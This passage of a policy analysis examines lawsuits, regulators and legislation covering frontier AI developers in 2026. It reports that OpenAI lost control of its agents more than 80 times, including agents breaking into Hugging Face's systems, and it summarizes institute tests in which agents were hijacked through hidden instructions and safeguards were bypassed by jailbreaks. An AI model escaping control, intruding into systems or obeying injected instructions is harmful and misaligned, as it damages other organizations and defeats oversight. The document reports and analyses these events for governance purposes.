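Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The number comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these were cyberattacks, and some may have been minor. They still matter to the case because Bonta has to show that the danger is continuing and that a judge should order changes.

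He makes two claims. The first is that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about its safety practices and by letting its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. The second is that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance because the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the value of testing that way. He makes no separate claim under SB 53, whose rule on loss of control covers only cases of death or injury.

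Engadget reported that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments. These orders may matter more than the fines, which depend on how a court counts violations. At $2,500 per violation for each of the two named defendants, the fines would total $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents, or $5 billion if it found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians and counted each of them. Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost it far more than $400,000, but those profits would be hard to calculate for a research test.

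OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. The objection has some merit, although attorneys general have also taken on other developers. In January, Bonta himself ordered xAI to stop distributing sexual deepfakes, and Virginia and Oregon have sued companies owned by Musk. A better test of Bonta's independence would be his response to a comparable loss of control at Anthropic, which matters about as much to California's economy as OpenAI does.

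The table compares the suits against OpenAI. As of December 2026, no court was publicly known to have ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law in any of them.

| Suit | Legal basis | Claims about children and consumers | Claims about wider dangers | Main orders sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, June 1, with a motion on September 28 | Unfair and deceptive practices, negligence, product liability, fraud, public nuisance | Suicide, violence, addiction, children's data | Extinction as one of ChatGPT's dangers; rogue agents in the motion | No new models without outside approval; no ChatGPT for minors in Florida |
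| Eight states, October 14 | Consumer protection, public nuisance | Self-harm, delusions, planning of violence, bad medical advice | Rogue agents, self-improving models | Changes to ChatGPT; no self-improving models unless aligned; in Arkansas, a halt to testing |
| California, November 16 | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Misleading statements about safety | Break-ins by agents, threats to infrastructure | Monitoring and secure testing; surrender of profits |

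### Harms that have not happened

The attorneys general are asking judges to prevent disasters by applying laws written mainly to stop dishonest selling and river pollution. How well this works depends on the type of claim.

Deception claims are the easiest to bring before anyone is hurt. If a company falsely says that it tests its models under strict controls, an attorney general can sue over that statement. But such a claim only covers what the company chose to say. A developer that promised nothing could be just as dangerous and harder to sue this way, so lawyers may advise companies to say less about safety. California's SB 53 partly solves this problem by requiring large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it.

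Claims of unfairness and nuisance don't require a broken promise, but they require a judge to weigh a danger against a benefit. That is difficult when the danger is a rare catastrophe. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing 100,000 deaths, an average of ten deaths a year. A court would take that many deaths from a car or a drug seriously. If the chance were 1 in a million, the average would be one death every ten years. Nobody can currently measure the chance well enough to tell these cases apart, and expert witnesses for each side would give very different numbers.

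Evidence of smaller failures can help here. Before July 2026, an attorney general who argued that an AI system might escape and attack computers would have had to rely on predictions. Bonta can now point to a company that was hacked. He still can't show that an agent is likely to cause mass casualties, but he may not need to, since secure test environments would reduce both dangers.

Negligence and product liability claims depend most on past injuries. A plaintiff seeking damages must show that the defendant caused someone harm, so these parts of Florida's case can compensate for deaths but can do little about a model that nobody has used yet.

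Public nuisance claims against manufacturers have a mixed record. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of opioids, a legal product. But states have used the same kind of claim to negotiate large settlements, and attorneys general secured $7.4 billion from Purdue Pharma, another opioid maker. The Oklahoma ruling threatens the claims that ChatGPT itself is a nuisance more than it threatens California's claim, which concerns what OpenAI did in its own tests. Intruding into someone else's computers is also closer to a traditional nuisance than selling a product is.

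Judges also prefer orders that a company can clearly obey or disobey. An order to keep test systems disconnected from the internet meets that standard fairly well, but an order not to build self-improving models unless they are aligned with human values doesn't, because researchers have no agreed test of alignment. The boldest requests in these lawsuits are therefore probably the least likely to succeed.

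Even successful litigation may come too late. Dozens of states sued Meta in October 2023. In August 2026, the company settled claims by nearly every state, agreeing to pay $18 billion and add safety measures for children on Facebook and Instagram. If the October 2026 suits against OpenAI took equally long, they would end in August 2029, after several more generations of models. A temporary injunction could take effect much sooner, but Florida is the only state publicly known to have asked for one.

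Lawsuits may make companies more secretive too. Uthmeier's motion relies on Altman's public warnings about AI, and Bonta's complaint relies on incidents that OpenAI reported. Rivals might respond by warning the public less and investigating their own agents less thoroughly. Subpoenas can't force a company to reveal records it never made. Laws requiring every large developer to look for and report such incidents would reduce this problem.

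### Elections and party

Attorneys general have electoral reasons to sue an unpopular industry. Uthmeier was appointed by Governor Ron DeSantis and had to win election in November 2026 to keep the job, according to WLRN's *Florida GOP sues to block Democratic ad, but judge declines immediate ban* (2026). He filed his motion five weeks before the vote, and it is written partly for the public. In it, he tells OpenAI that he is "answering your cry for help" by asking a court to restrain the company.

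The other eight states sued 20 days before the election, and six of them were choosing an attorney general that year. About 30 of the 50 states were doing so, so a random group of eight would have included about five. The timing of the suits may reflect the campaign, but the mix of states doesn't show that officials facing an election were more likely to sue. Bonta sued 13 days after the election, so his suit could not have won him votes in it.

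An official who wants votes may still do useful work. As Peltzman's model predicts, electoral motives produce steadier pressure on dangers that voters notice, and the suits filed before the election lead with children and suicide. There is almost no evidence yet on whether attorneys general will keep paying for difficult litigation once the headlines stop, because the oldest of these suits was only six months old in December 2026.

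Florida offers some evidence that a state will give up money to pursue a technology company. *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, in Hindustan Times, reports that only Florida and New Mexico rejected the Meta settlement. If the participating states divided the $18 billion by population, Florida's share would have been more than $1 billion. Uthmeier may be hoping for more money from his own case, but he has given up a large and certain sum in the meantime. Florida's interest in AI also predates his campaign, since DeSantis had warned about it at public events for several years.

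Eight of the ten attorneys general who have sued OpenAI are Republicans, even though President Trump wants light federal rules and few state ones. Part of the explanation is that his December 2025 order exempted state child-safety laws from the federal override it proposed, so a Republican who sues to protect children from chatbots is not openly defying him. The request to stop self-improving models is much harder to reconcile with his policy. Kris Kobach of Kansas said the states were "not going to hold our breath" for federal legislation, as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

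Democrats have also been active. Jennings and Bonta negotiated the restructuring conditions, New York's attorney general reportedly led the June investigation, and Kris Mayes of Arizona joined the seven Republicans in October. Bipartisan support is useful to advocates of AI safety because no single election will remove all of either party's attorneys general. That support may not extend to every goal, though. Protecting children is popular in both parties, while catastrophic risk became prominent in these cases only after the Hugging Face attack.

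### Small staffs and outside lawyers

Mike Hilgers, Nebraska's attorney general, has "six or seven lawyers" on his consumer team on any given day, according to Bloomberg Law's *States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate Big Privacy Settlements*. He said his whole office would fit in a corner of one floor of California's or Texas's. Offices this small can't match OpenAI's legal budget, and they would struggle even more to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. Much of what the states know about rogue agents comes from OpenAI's own reports. Bonta's much larger office in California said the company had not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times.

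One solution is to hire private firms that work for a share of the winnings. One firm that brings privacy cases for states typically receives 20%, according to contracts Bloomberg Law obtained. In *Retention of Special Counsel*, Iowa's attorney general asked for permission to hire the firm Kibler Fowler & Cave on these terms to investigate and possibly sue OpenAI. Keller Postman announced in *Florida Files First-in-the-Nation Lawsuit Against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) that it is Florida's outside counsel against OpenAI. Uthmeier has said many of the firms working for Florida charge reduced rates or take a share of the winnings.

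Such firms are more independent of AI companies in one respect, because their income depends on beating the defendant and they have little reason to please it in the hope of a job. The SEC's lawyers had no outside employers of this kind. Taxpayers also pay nothing if the case fails, which lets a small state bring a suit it couldn't otherwise afford.

But a law firm that earns a share of the money has little financial reason to pursue anything else. Suppose OpenAI offers either to pay $500 million and make vague promises, or to pay $50 million and accept independent testing of every new model. With a 20% share, the firm would earn $100 million from the first settlement and $10 million from the second. The attorney general makes the final decision but would rely on the firm's advice, and might have no one in the office who could judge what the testing was worth.

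This bias matters most for catastrophic risk, because outside lawyers can take a share of the damages for deaths that have occurred, but preventing a disaster produces no damages. Florida's request for an injunction shows that an office with outside counsel can still ask for preventive measures. Only a settlement would show whether Florida would give up those measures for more money. A state could reduce the conflict by paying outside lawyers a fixed fee for the parts of a case that seek safety measures.

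Outside lawyers can also be politically close to the official who hires them. Charles Cooper served on Uthmeier's transition team, and his firm is handling Florida's case against Snapchat for a share of the winnings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boies Schiller, Cooper & Kirk Team Up With Republican Florida AG*. Cooper describes the two sides as "mission aligned", and they may well be. But an attorney general who depends on such firms may choose defendants partly for their ability to pay, which would favor suits against the richest developers rather than the most careless ones. AI companies' donations to the attorneys general's campaign committees create the opposite pressure, but an official subject to both pressures is still not independent.

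### California's dependence on AI investment

None of the nine states that sued before California is home to a leading frontier developer. An attorney general in Idaho or West Virginia can ask a court to restrict OpenAI's research with little harm to the local economy, but Bonta can't. The Los Angeles Times reports that California attracts about 90% of American venture capital, or three times as much as all the other states combined. These figures conflict, since 90% would be nine times as much, but either would give state officials a strong reason to keep the industry happy.

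The restructuring deal contains a hint that this mattered. Bonta presented OpenAI's promise to remain in California as one of his achievements, although where a company is based has no obvious effect on the safety of its models or the use of charitable assets. Such a promise benefits the state's budget, and an official who bargains for it may accept weaker terms on other issues. Nothing public shows that Bonta did so.

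Bonta's lawsuit is better evidence that California's dependence on AI money does not prevent enforcement. But he asked for less than some other states did. The secure testing and monitoring he requested would probably delay OpenAI's research, while the approval requirement Florida requested or the halt Arkansas requested could stop parts of it. He may have been reluctant to hurt the local economy, as the bank supervisors were, or he may have wanted an order that a court would actually grant, as a good lawyer would. The settlement terms he would accept may help distinguish these explanations, especially if he gives up safety measures in exchange for another promise to invest in the state.

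## The record of national regulators and AI safety institutes

The attorneys general who sued OpenAI mostly keep their jobs until the next election, whatever the president thinks of the suits. But the president can replace most national officials who work on AI in the United States, or change their instructions, at any time. American AI policy has changed direction more than once since January 2025, so there is a record of what happened to federal bodies' safety work when it did. Britain and the European Union offer a partial comparison.

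### From fighting state laws to "super intelligence"

President Trump scrapped his predecessor's AI policies as soon as he returned to office. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls those policies overreaching and harmful. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It told the attorney general to form a litigation task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge such laws, and it made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the order also asked other agencies to consider withholding their grants.

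There is a good case for one national standard, at least for frontier models. A developer trains one model for the whole country, and a catastrophe would not stop at a state line. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah who opposes broad preemption, accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. On the same panel, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, complained about laws that make websites verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. He said such conflicts cost small companies most. The administration also argues that a patchwork of state rules would hold the country back in competing with China.

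The financial version of this case is weaker. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA's chief economist expects preemption to save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About 94% of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the trade group's guess about how much state laws slow adoption.

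Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a president cannot block state laws by executive order. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, agreed. Butler also wrote in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025) that there was no evidence that AI companies were unable to comply with existing laws.

The administration's proposals also offered nothing to people who accepted the argument for a single national rule on catastrophic risk. According to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026), the administration's legislative framework of March 2026 called on Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", but opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI, preferring existing regulators and industry-led standards. The protections Lennett lists concern children,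 scams, energy costs and digital copies of people's voices and faces, and none deals with catastrophic risk.

The White House could also stop state bills without any new law. Fiefia wrote a bill much like California's SB 53, and it cleared a committee of the Utah House without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill went no further. The letter may not have been the only reason, but sending it took almost no effort, and there was no order for a court to review. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

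By the summer of 2026 the administration had begun to treat advanced AI as a security problem too. The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, still rejects "overly burdensome regulation", but it adds that advanced AI creates national security concerns that agencies need to address together. After the summer's hacking incidents, Trump signed another order on September 29, titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". "Super intelligence" is now the administration's term for AI in general. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs a Super Intelligence Force that coordinates the federal work.

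The Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that it absorbed the staff and open cases of the earlier task force created to sue states. The new unit therefore coordinates prosecutions of people who misuse AI and has also inherited the campaign against state AI laws. Under its founding memorandum, it must also advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

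The memorandum mostly describes outside threats, such as foreign governments, criminal organizations and fraudsters. In the Hugging Face attack, however, a developer lost control of its own agents. The memorandum does mention corporate actors engaged in "other unlawful conduct", which could include a careless developer, and one of the task force's leaders said the department would press companies to maintain internal safeguards. The task force has asked prosecutors to notify it when they open an AI case and again before they bring charges or settle. This could prevent offices from duplicating work or contradicting each other, but it also gives the department's political leadership two chances to discourage a case against a company the president likes. The task force was a month old in December 2026, so it had no record to show how its leaders would use the notices.

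### The Pentagon and Anthropic's guardrails

The Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic is the clearest case of a national body using its power against a safeguard. In March 2026, the department gave the company a designation meant mainly to keep military systems free of suppliers that an enemy could use for sabotage or spying. It did so because Anthropic kept its limits on autonomous weapons.

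The department had a reasonable argument that the government should decide, because voters choose the president, who answers for how the armed forces fight, and don't choose Anthropic's managers. A commander also needs to know that a tool will work in an emergency, and a supplier that can forbid a lawful use has a kind of veto over military policy. But a developer may know better than its customer when a model is too unreliable to choose targets. A company is also normally free to decline work it considers dangerous, and a customer that dislikes the terms can buy from someone else.

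The designation can cost a company business with the department's other contractors as well as with the department itself. Rivals could see that keeping a guardrail had become commercially risky, and some may have decided to be more flexible, although that would be hard to prove. The department had its own reasons, so this was probably not capture by industry, but officials' motives for weakening such limits may matter little to people who want developers to keep them.

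### The Federal Trade Commission without removal protection

Congress designed the FTC as a bipartisan commission of five members with seven-year terms. Trump fired its two Democrats in March 2025, leaving only two members, both Republicans. The commission's treatment of AI companies changed, but it did not become lenient in every case.

In December 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission canceled a 2024 order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool that could mass-produce fake customer reviews, and cited the president's AI plan as a reason. The commission's Republicans had voted against the case in 2024, so the reversal came more from a change in membership than from commissioners changing their views. But in September 2025 the Republican-led commission had also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions.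 Its work on child safety survived the change of leadership better than its action on consumer fraud did in Rytr's case, and the president's order against state AI laws also spared child safety.

On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on its policy statement on preempting state AI laws. Trump's December order had asked for the statement and supplied its legal theory. Federal law forbids deceptive practices, so a state law that makes an AI model change a truthful answer arguably requires deception. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast. The statement would not bind judges, but a company could cite it when a state sues. Even if the theory is correct, it applies poorly to catastrophic risk, since a law that requires a developer to report a stolen model, for example, does not make the model say anything false.

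At the end of September 2026, an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating AI companies, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The FTC can therefore oppose state AI laws and still investigate the companies those laws cover. A probe of the whole industry looks less like retaliation than a probe of Anthropic alone would have. No results were public by December.

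The vote on preemption came two days after the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. The 6–3 majority overruled nearly everything in *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect FTC commissioners from being fired without cause. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that such officials "exercise the president’s power, not their own, and thus must be responsible to him", quoted in Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026). Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, called it "a power unknown even to the English Crown".

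The majority's reasoning appeals to people who want stricter AI rules because a president elected on a promise to control AI would no longer have to wait years for a predecessor's commissioners to leave. But the next president could drop the policy just as quickly, and companies that expect this have less reason to spend money on complying.

The ruling also means that Congress probably cannot give officials at an AI regulator both the power to stop a dangerous release and protection from being dismissed for using it. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), all that remains of the old rule is that an agency may fall outside the president's removal power if it exercises "no part of the executive power". An agency that writes binding rules or punishes developers almost certainly exercises some. Congress might still be able to protect the head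 of a body that only tests models and publishes the results, though no court has said so.

### The FRONTIER Act and the new Congress

Congress could settle the dispute over state laws by passing a statute. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft that would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI models (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). A group of 203 state legislators from 42 states objected to the freeze. The sponsors then split up the draft and introduced its safety rules in July as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

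The July bill would have barred states from placing new duties on developers in three areas connected with catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would have kept their general consumer laws, laws protecting minors, and rules for people and companies that use AI. Most claims in the suits the attorneys general brought against OpenAI rest on such general laws, so the bill would probably not have blocked them. But OpenAI could have argued that an order to change its testing was a new duty on a developer.

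The July bill was stricter than California's SB 53 on most points, although safety advocates usually worry that preemption will replace a strong state law with a weak federal one. The table relies on the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which may leave out exceptions in the bill.

| Provision | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Over 10²⁶ calculations, $50 million in revenue and $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years |
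| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it leads to death or injury | Reportable |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Reportable |
| Outside checks | None | Yearly audits; continuous assessment of the very largest developers |
| Maximum fine for breaking the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day |
| Power to suspend a model | None | Commerce secretary, if catastrophe is imminent |
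| Who can seek fines | California's attorney general | The US attorney general and any state attorney general who opts in |

Under these terms, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack as a loss of control, which SB 53 did not require. A single violation that lasted a year could have cost a developer $365 million. State attorneys general would have lost the power to enforce some state laws but gained the right to enforce a federal one. ARI, a group that advocates for AI safety rules, published *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). One concern is that states could not have added stronger duties later if developers found ways around the federal ones.

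The bill would also have given one official a lot of power. The commerce secretary could have suspended the development, release or internal use of a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days on a final one, with renewals only on fresh evidence. The developer could have demanded a hearing and gone to court. No other federal official could have restricted a model because of an imminent catastrophe, so if the secretary had refused to act, the rest of the government would have needed another reason to intervene.

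The current commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, shows why the choice of official matters. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with his family influenced his decisions. The inquiry arose from his department's handling of an Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling chips. Such influence has not been proven, and the department says it followed proper procedure. But Nvidia sells chips to most frontier developers, so a secretary whose family has an interest in the company would have a financial reason to hesitate before suspending a large model.

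On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would override state laws only where they were weaker than the federal one. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, a state could demand a report within three days but could not allow 30. It would be harder to decide whether a state law was stricter overall if it required fewer audits but let the auditors see more. Companies would still face different rules in different states, which was the main thing the industry hoped to avoid. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

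The midterm elections explain much of Trahan's confidence. From January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They can pass a bill in the House without Republicans, but they need four Republican votes to reach the 60 that most Senate bills require. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him. A Democratic Congress may therefore be able to block a preemption law that the industry wants but not pass the safety law its own leaders want.

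Congress can investigate without the president's signature. Incoming committee chairs will be able to subpoena companies and officials, and Democrats have signaled that they will look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents. But the chairs may not cooperate with one another. Some of them lobbied against a special committee on AI because it would have taken subjects away from their own committees, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite.

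A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus includes more than two dozen House members of both parties. It plans to respond rapidly to AI incidents, using its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community to find out what happened. This could give Congress facts within days, but the first explanation of an accident could come from the company responsible for it, a simple form of information capture.

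### Two safety institutes with new names

In 2025 the American and British governments both removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain went first, renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February. The government said the institute would focus on serious threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day it announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. That gave the British government a commercial reason to stay on good terms with a company whose models its institute tests.

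The American change, in June 2025, sounded more hostile to the old mission. Lutnick said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The renamed institute, CAISI, was to serve as industry's main government contact for testing, assess foreign AI systems, and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. But it kept its work on weapons and cyber risks. In both countries, officials interested in catastrophic risk lost less than those interested in bias, a subject that had fallen out of political favor.

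The British institute started with far more money than the American one. The British government gave the task force that became its institute an initial £100 million in 2023, while Congress gave the American institute about $10 million in 2024. The June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have provided $300 million over three years and established CAISI in law. Legal status would have protected it from quiet abolition, but the commerce secretary would have appointed its director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A president who disliked the institute's findings could still have had the director replaced.

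CAISI needed steadier leadership as well as money, since its first director left in early 2025 and Collin Burns lasted four days the next year. It kept testing throughout, and its more than 40 evaluations show that technical staff can get a lot done while politicians argue about who should lead them. The number doesn't show how freely the staff could choose what to test or publish.

Both institutes have published findings that AI companies would not welcome. In January 2025, before its renaming, the American institute tested how easily an attacker could hijack an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by hiding instructions in the material it read. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, and a new attack developed by the institute worked 81% of the time. In December 2025 the British institute reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had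 tested, though some safeguards had become much harder to defeat.

After the renaming, one of CAISI's most prominent reports concerned the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When CAISI used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The finding may be correct and useful to customers. But it was also welcome to American companies and to an administration that wanted their models to dominate the world market, so it provides little evidence about CAISI's independence from either. An equally blunt report on an American developer's newest model would provide much more.

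### What testing by consent can achieve

Voluntary testing works best when the developer also wants to find the flaws. In 2025 CAISI found a way to take control of computer systems that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent could reach, and it worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A regulator with full legal powers might have needed longer just to agree on the terms of access, and the law might not have required developers to supply the versions with reduced safeguards that they now provide voluntarily.

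Testing that depends on a developer's consent is much less useful when the developer has something to hide. Suppose companies release 20 models in a year, four of them dangerous, and withhold three of the dangerous ones from testing. The institute would find one dangerous model among the 17 it saw, or about 6%, when the true share was 20%. The public would get a false impression even if every test was accurate. This can happen without bad faith, since a developer in a hurry may skip both the institute's testing and other safety work on the same model.

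Developers can also limit how well the institute tests. The June 2026 order gave the government early access to powerful new models for up to 30 days, down from 90 in a draft, according to GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*. The shorter period gets useful products to customers sooner, but it leaves less time for tests whose results depend on how long testers keep trying, such as attempts to break a safeguard. If a test would take 60 days, testers have to either do half of it or choose an easier one.

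An institute that relies on developers' goodwill may also avoid publishing bad news. If it embarrasses a developer this year, the developer might offer less access next year, and the staff could sincerely decide that keeping access does more for safety than one critical report. The problem resembles the one Laffont and Tirole studied, except that the benefit the company can withhold is access to its models. Outsiders would struggle to detect this caution, because the institute would publish nothing whether it had found no problems or had kept quiet about them. If the institute published a list of every model it asked to test, including those it did not receive, outsiders could more easily notice both missing models and missing reports.

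Developers could be more honest in voluntary testing if they know a regulator can demand the same information later, because they have less to gain by withholding it. Since August 2026, European officials have been able to demand such information from companies that offer their models in the EU.

### The EU AI Office's first four months

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. It can request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines. National authorities supervise most other AI systems. Providers of the most advanced models must address large-scale risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Officials can also evaluate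 a model before its release and restrict access to it (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. That is far more than California can impose for a violation of SB 53. On paper, no other body in this comparison has both a duty to address catastrophic risk and so much power over companies.

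The office used its powers quickly but cautiously. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, which is more a copyright issue than a safety one.

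It is unclear what the first requests legally required of companies. Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, but Mätzler reports that the office titled them "simple" requests. For AI systems, according to Mondaq, companies don't have to answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer. If the same rule applied to these requests, silence would have been safer than a false answer, though the office could still respond to silence by starting its own evaluation.

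After the summer's incidents, the Commission became more insistent. A spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German report. By November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further details, including how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). As of early December 2026, the office was not publicly known to have restricted a model or fined a developer under the AI Act.

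These questions show how much the office still depends on the companies. European officials mostly rely on OpenAI to tell them how many times it lost control of its agents. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, several advocacy groups and researchers warned that the most demanding duties in the Act rest on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about matters such as test results and computing power. The groups favor strict enforcement, as does the Future of Life Institute, which publishes Uuk's newsletter, but the weakness described in the letter is real.

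The Commission is building secure environments where its staff can test advanced models, and it is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. It will also need enough people to do the testing. In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 employees, but they also worked on research funding, robotics and innovation policy, among other subjects, so only some of them could have evaluated a frontier model. The office can also draw on a panel of independent scientists. In November, a separate advisory forum elected one co-chair from a civil society group and one from an AI company, which at least makes the competing interests visible.

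The Commission has shown in competition cases that it will punish large American companies. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, and in September Google changed how it displayed search results. The Commission may find AI safety rules harder to enforce, because a safety case may depend on what happened inside a laboratory in California rather than on conduct that officials can observe on a website. Withdrawing a popular model from the market would also anger its European users and probably the American government.

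Political pressure led the EU to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems through the Omnibus, but the AI Office still got its powers over general-purpose models on time. It has held those powers under only one Commission, which took office in December 2024 and should serve until 2029. Its American counterparts have been through a change of president, but the AI Office has not yet had to enforce the Act under leaders who did not want it enforced.

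## Rules that keep officials independent of AI companies

Lawmakers can set rules on who can dismiss officials at the EU's AI Office, who funds it, and which jobs its staff may take next. They can do this without knowing who will run the office in 2030 or whether that person will want to enforce the AI Act. Governments have tried most of these rules at older regulators, with mixed results.

### Protection from dismissal

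An official who serves a seven-year term and can be dismissed only for misconduct doesn't have to please the president. The best-known evidence for this kind of protection comes from central banks. Alesina and Summers (1993) found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation between 1955 and 1988, without clearly slower growth. However, voters' hatred of inflation may explain both the low inflation and the independence of the central banks.

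After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress can give little of this protection to federal officials with power over AI companies. But the ruling rests on the US Constitution's grant of executive power to the president, so it doesn't stop states from protecting their own AI regulators. An earlier draft of California's SB 813 proposed a separate commission on AI standards and safety, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted law gives the work to an existing agency, whose head the governor appoints.

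Politicians who can't dismiss regulators can still cut their agency's budget or leave its seats empty. Protection from dismissal also keeps poor regulators in office. Suppose a commission has five members on staggered seven-year terms, so that one seat opens about every 17 months. A new president would wait roughly three to four years to appoint a majority, whether the president wanted to tighten the rules or stop enforcing them.

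### Appropriations, levies and drug-review fees

A legislature can fund a regulator from taxes, from a levy on every company in the industry, or from fees that a company pays for a decision. A regulator funded by taxes doesn't take money directly from companies, but they can lobby legislators to underfund it. A levy spares taxpayers the expense, and no company can withhold it to punish a decision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, recovers nearly all of its budget from the businesses it regulates, but Congress decides how much it may spend.

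Fees for decisions carry more risk, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) shows. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA so that it can hire more reviewers. In return, it aims to decide on 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of urgent ones within six. The fee for a full application was about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026. Company fees fund about two thirds of the agency's work on human drugs.

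A company pays a fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so no single payment rewards the agency for leniency. The pressure on the FDA comes from its review deadlines and from the fact that Congress must renew the fees every five years, after the agency has negotiated its goals with the industry.

The money sped up reviews. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. The share of new drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons rose only slightly, from 3.1% of those approved from 1986 to 1992 to 3.5% of those approved from 1993 to 2000. But Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had more than five times the odds of a later safety withdrawal, a difference that such averages could hide.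 FDA staff disputed the data, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

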